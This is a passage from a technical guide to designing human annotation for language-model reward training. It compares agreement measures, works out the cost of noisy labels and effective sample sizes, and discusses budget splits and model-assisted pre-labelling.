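As $d$ grows, this approaches $2a/(2a+b+c)$, which is F1. When a long response has only a few short marks, correcting for chance hardly changes the score. But two annotators who each mark a random half of the words will have an F1 of about 0.5 by chance. Chance agreement could matter for long marks like those in CH-Wang's data, which averaged roughly 80 words.

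Unitizing alpha includes a correction for chance. ("Unitizing" means deciding where the units begin and end.) Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the simplest version, $D_o$ is the share of the text that one annotator marked and the other didn't. $D_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how much text the annotators marked and how long the marked stretches were. In Krippendorff's example, two people mark a text of 76 positions and differ on 26 of them, so $D_o$ is 0.34. $D_e$ is 0.52, which gives an alpha of 0.34. Other versions leave out unmarked text or treat some categories as closer together than others. These versions give values as high as 0.74 on the same marks, so a team should choose its version before seeing the results.

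Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, first matches each annotator's spans with the other's. In the usual version, the cost of matching two spans that start at $s_1$ and $s_2$, end at $e_1$ and $e_2$, and have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ is

$$\left(\frac{|s_1 - s_2| + |e_1 - e_2|}{l_1 + l_2}\right)^2$$

plus a charge if their categories differ. A span without a partner costs 1. Matching "1899" with "in 1899" costs 0.07, and matching it with "opened in 1899" costs 0.31. The method finds the cheapest set of matches, and gamma is 1 minus the ratio of that cost to the cost for randomly placed spans.

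Gamma is the better choice when the number of separate faults matters. If one annotator marks a passage as a single long error and another marks two adjacent errors covering the same words, the simplest form of alpha counts this as perfect agreement, while gamma penalizes the unmatched span. Free software for both is available at *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) calls correcting for chance an open problem, and neither measure solves it.

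The same labels can score higher or lower depending on the agreement measure. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, agreement between English speakers was 0.82 by line-level kappa, 0.77 by span-level F1 and 0.69 by gamma. The three measures fell in the same order in all five languages. A team should use one measure throughout the pilot and compare its results only with published figures that use the same measure.

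Calculating F1 for both spans and whole sentences helps to show why annotators disagree. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) did this for passages that annotators had labelled by function, such as "rule" or "analysis". For several labels, F1 rose when the researchers expanded the spans to full sentences, so some of the disagreement was only about boundaries. If F1 rises a lot in a pilot, sentence labels will probably lose little and be easier to collect. (If annotators divide a response into steps themselves, the team needs a measure for boundaries, such as WindowDiff, where 0 means perfect agreement.)

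### When an unmarked span is an omission

Low overlap doesn't always mean that annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators never mark anything wrongly, but each finds a random share $p$ of the faults. They share $p^2$ of the faults and each marks $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{p + p} = p$$

An F1 of 0.5 between two annotators could mean that each misses half of the faults but would accept all of the other's marks. A second pass can test this by having annotators review a colleague's marks, delete those they reject, and add any faults still missing.

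*MQM Re-Annotation* did this with professional translators, and also had them review their own earlier marks. In their own work, they deleted 10% to 11% of the marks but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. In a colleague's work, they deleted 25% and 21%, and added 59% and 55%. Missed errors evidently explain much of the low agreement in the first pass, when character F1 was between about 0.31 and 0.35, but not all of it, since F1 was still below 0.4 after both sides had reviewed.

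Reviewers can also leave a mark in place without properly checking it. To measure this, the researchers planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one reviewer left 79%. Planted marks are easy to add to a pilot and help identify reviewers whose acceptances are unreliable.

Two independent first passes also give a rough estimate of how many faults both annotators missed. If one marks 40 faults, the other marks 50, and they share 25, the second annotator found 62.5% of the first one's faults. If the second annotator found the same share of all faults, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. The two annotators found 65 between them, so they missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to notice the same obvious faults.

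In *ClaimPT*, annotators agreed much better on three details of a claim, including who made it, than on what to mark as a claim. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.93 for those details and 0.50 for finding claims, but only 0.44 for another detail, what the claim was about. When annotators agree on the details but not on what to mark, asking them to read more carefully or adding a second reader will probably help more than defining the categories more clearly.

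### The price of noise

Agreement matters to the budget because noisy labels contain less information. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, each option is right half the time, and two annotators err independently at rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Chance agreement is one half, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 2p_o - 1 = (1-2e)^2$$

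If each label is recorded as +1 or −1, errors shrink the average label from its error-free value, $\mu$, to $(1-2e)\mu$. This average might measure how strongly people prefer answers that give a reason. Dividing by $1-2e$ restores it but multiplies the variance by $1/(1-2e)^2$, or $1/\kappa$. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the team needs about $1/\kappa$ times as many labels to match the precision of error-free ones.

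CH-Wang's annotators had a kappa of 0.47 when they compared responses. This implies an error rate of about 0.16, so they would need to provide about 2.1 times as many labels as error-free annotators. With a 100-item pilot, the margin of error puts that multiple anywhere from 1.6 to 3.4.

The calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose both annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, perhaps because a fluent answer contains a false date that neither of them checks. The same kappa of 0.47 then implies a total error rate of 26%, and the multiplier is 4.4. If the shared mistakes always favor fluent answers, collecting more labels won't correct the bias.

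It also assumes that there is a right answer, but much disagreement over preferences is legitimate variation, as Xu and colleagues describe. Where tastes differ, $e$ isn't an error rate, and the team needs enough people to represent its users.

The multiplier is also too low when true preferences are strong, because error-free labels would vary little and errors add most of the variance. With $\mu = 0.8$ and a kappa of 0.47, the correct multiplier is 4.1 instead of 2.1.

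Finally, the formula requires balanced labels. If annotators give a share $p$ of items one of the two labels,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{e(1-e)}{p(1-p)}$$

If annotators have an error rate of 5%, kappa is 0.81 when labels are balanced. If only 10% of sentences are false, annotators with the same error rate will label 14% false, and kappa will be 0.61. A lower kappa for sentence labels than for comparisons therefore doesn't prove that annotators make more mistakes on sentences.

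The same arithmetic helps in deciding whether to label each item more than once. At an error rate of 16%, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong about 7% of the time. An item labeled three times is therefore worth about 0.75 of an error-free label, while three items labeled once each are worth 3 × 0.47, or 1.4. If prompts are plentiful, single labels on new items are the better use of a training budget. Repeated labels are still necessary for measuring agreement and building a reliable test set.

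### What 20 hours buys

If the pilot allows 20 hours of annotation for each unit, then by the timings from CH-Wang and colleagues, that is enough for about 172 comparisons at 419 seconds each, or about 158 pairs of responses with marked spans at 455 seconds each. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 spans per response, or 9.4 per pair of responses. A model turns each disliked span into an edit pair, so the 158 pairs of responses produce about 1,485 edit pairs.

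That is far more pairs, but many of them share a source. Edits to one answer concern the same prompt, often the same weakness, and always the same annotator's taste. If each source gives $m$ pairs and the information in any two of them has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be for independent pairs. The effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

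Nobody measured $r$ in this study, so the values below are assumptions.

| Pairs that count as related | Pairs per source, $m$ | Effective pairs at $r = 0.5$ | Effective pairs at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits to both responses | 9.4 | 286 | 173 |
| Only edits to the same response | 4.7 | 521 | 343 |

If all 9.4 edits are related and $r$ is 0.9, the 1,485 edit pairs are worth no more than 172 independent comparisons. But CH-Wang's annotators also chose the better response in every pair they marked, so the choice is between 172 comparisons and 158 comparisons plus the edit pairs. Giving up 14 comparisons to get the edit pairs is probably worthwhile even if $r$ is high, as long as most of the edits are improvements.

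The case for marking depends on the responses taking a long time to read. If comparing two short answers takes 60 seconds and marking them still adds 36, then 20 hours is enough for 1,200 comparisons without marks or 750 with them, and the marks have to make up for the 450 lost comparisons. Each team should redo this calculation with its own times.

A team can roughly estimate $r$ by training on two sets of equal size, one with a single edit from each of many responses and the other with every edit from a few. If the two models perform equally well, edits from the same response contain nearly as much new information as edits from different responses. In CH-Wang's study, training on 277 edits and on 1,303 edits gave similar results. This is consistent with a high $r$, although the model may have had little left to learn from edits of this kind.

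The effective number doesn't account for edits that make the text worse. If a blind check of the two versions shows that 10% of the pairs are wrong, and the errors are independent, each pair is worth about $(1-0.2)^2$, or 0.64, of an error-free pair.

### Training and judging small models

Time, agreement and pair counts are only indirect evidence that a unit is useful. Kocmi and colleagues found low agreement on individual error spans, yet ESA and an independent set of MQM labels ranked 94.9% of pairs of translation systems the same way, because averaging over many labels had removed much of the noise. The team has to train models to find out whether the noise also averages out in training.

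The team should spend the same amount of money on each unit, rather than collect the same number of labels. It should start the small models from the same checkpoint and put the same effort into tuning each one, including the choice of loss. It should also train each version with more than one random seed, since differences between runs of the same version can easily exceed the difference between units.

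Annotators then compare whole responses from the models on new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. A test that uses one of the training units would favor the model trained on that unit.

The number of comparisons this takes is easy to underestimate. To detect a win rate of $0.5 + \delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

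comparisons without ties. That is 196 for a win rate of 60% and 784 for 55%. Noise in the judgments makes this worse. If careful judges would prefer one model 60% of the time, judges with an error rate of 16% will prefer it about 57% of the time, and the team needs about 417 comparisons. At 419 seconds each, they would take 49 hours, more than the labels for two units.

A pilot of this size can therefore detect only large differences. The team can get more from it by using shorter test prompts, or by having a model judge most of the pairs and people judge a random sample. If no difference appears, the sensible choice is the unit that takes less work or that shows the faults the team most needs to see.

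### Mixing units

The team often needs more than one unit to cover the list of faults. For a model that answers factual questions, annotators might label each sentence as true or false, then choose the more complete of two answers. The sentence labels locate the wrong date in the Eiffel answer, and the comparison penalizes the missing reason. The team can train a separate reward model on each kind of label, as Wu and colleagues did.

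Annotators should do the detailed work first, as in ESA, where they mark errors and then rate the whole segment with their marks still visible. These ratings correlated better with the independent MQM labels than scores calculated from the marks alone (0.227 against 0.170 in one run and 0.250 against 0.236 in the other).

Scores calculated from marked errors have two weaknesses that an overall rating avoids. Repeating a text with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 points to 20, although the translation is no worse. A single mistake can also require two marks, for example when a wrong German verb makes its auxiliary wrong too.

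If the same people can do both tasks, they should usually give both labels in one reading. If one task needs experts, the team has to divide the budget. Suppose a label at unit $i$ costs $c_i$, has reliability $\kappa_i$, and informs a part of the reward with weight $w_i$. If each part's error variance is proportional to $1/(\kappa_i n_i)$, the weighted total is smallest when

$$n_i \propto \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\kappa_i\, c_i}}$$

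If expert sentence labels cost four times as much as comparisons, and both have the same weight and reliability, the team should buy half as many sentence labels as comparisons. Two thirds of the budget will then go to sentence labels. This rule is only a starting point because it assumes that the two kinds of label inform separate parts of the reward.

For whole-response labels, Shan and Shao point out that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a score. Scales that describe each level fall in between. A checklist works well for judging completeness if the team can list the facts in advance. Otherwise, a comparison works better.

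### Letting a model label first

A model can mark likely faults before a person reads the text. This works best for faults the person can verify quickly, because rejecting a false alarm then takes less time than searching the whole text. The model should therefore err toward marking too much. Kasner and colleagues consider this combination of model marking and human review promising, and recommend checking the model's marks against a sample that experts labelled by hand.

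*MQM Re-Annotation* found that professional translators marked errors better, and took no longer, when they started from a model's marks. In nearly every comparison, the resulting marks agreed better than marks made from scratch with a set that people had made and reviewed. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and translators added nearly two error marks for every one the models had made. Current models should miss fewer errors, though a team still has to measure this on its own task.

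The main risk of showing annotators a model's error marks is that they stop looking for errors the model missed. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* tested this by planting errors that the model had left unmarked. Annotators with model marks found 71% of them, compared with 56% for annotators working alone, and kept editing the model's marks at the same rate throughout the task, so assistance evidently didn't stop them from looking. The effect on their ratings is less reassuring, because they rated the damaged translation below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for annotators working alone.

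For questions of taste or interpretation, showing annotators the model's answer first is a bad idea. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions didn't save time; workers averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. These workers felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The models also scored higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels.

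As a compromise, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, showed annotators the model's label only after they had recorded their own. In several cases, the model's label reflected something they had missed, such as that the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably vegetarian. This order preserves the independent judgments but saves no time on the first pass, so it suits test sets and subjective labels better than large training sets.

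Assistance also makes agreement useless for estimating noise. Two annotators who accept every suggestion have a kappa of 1, however many of the suggestions are wrong. The $1/\kappa$ rule requires independent errors, so the team should withhold suggestions on a random tenth of the items and calculate kappa on those items.

Skipping items in which the model finds no faults can save more money than assistance does. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, this cut the budget by up to 24% and barely changed the ranking of translation systems. In a 20-hour budget, that would free almost five hours. But a training set needs correct examples too, and some of the skipped items will contain faults. Annotators should check a random sample of them, and the team should stop skipping if the sample contains more than a few faults.
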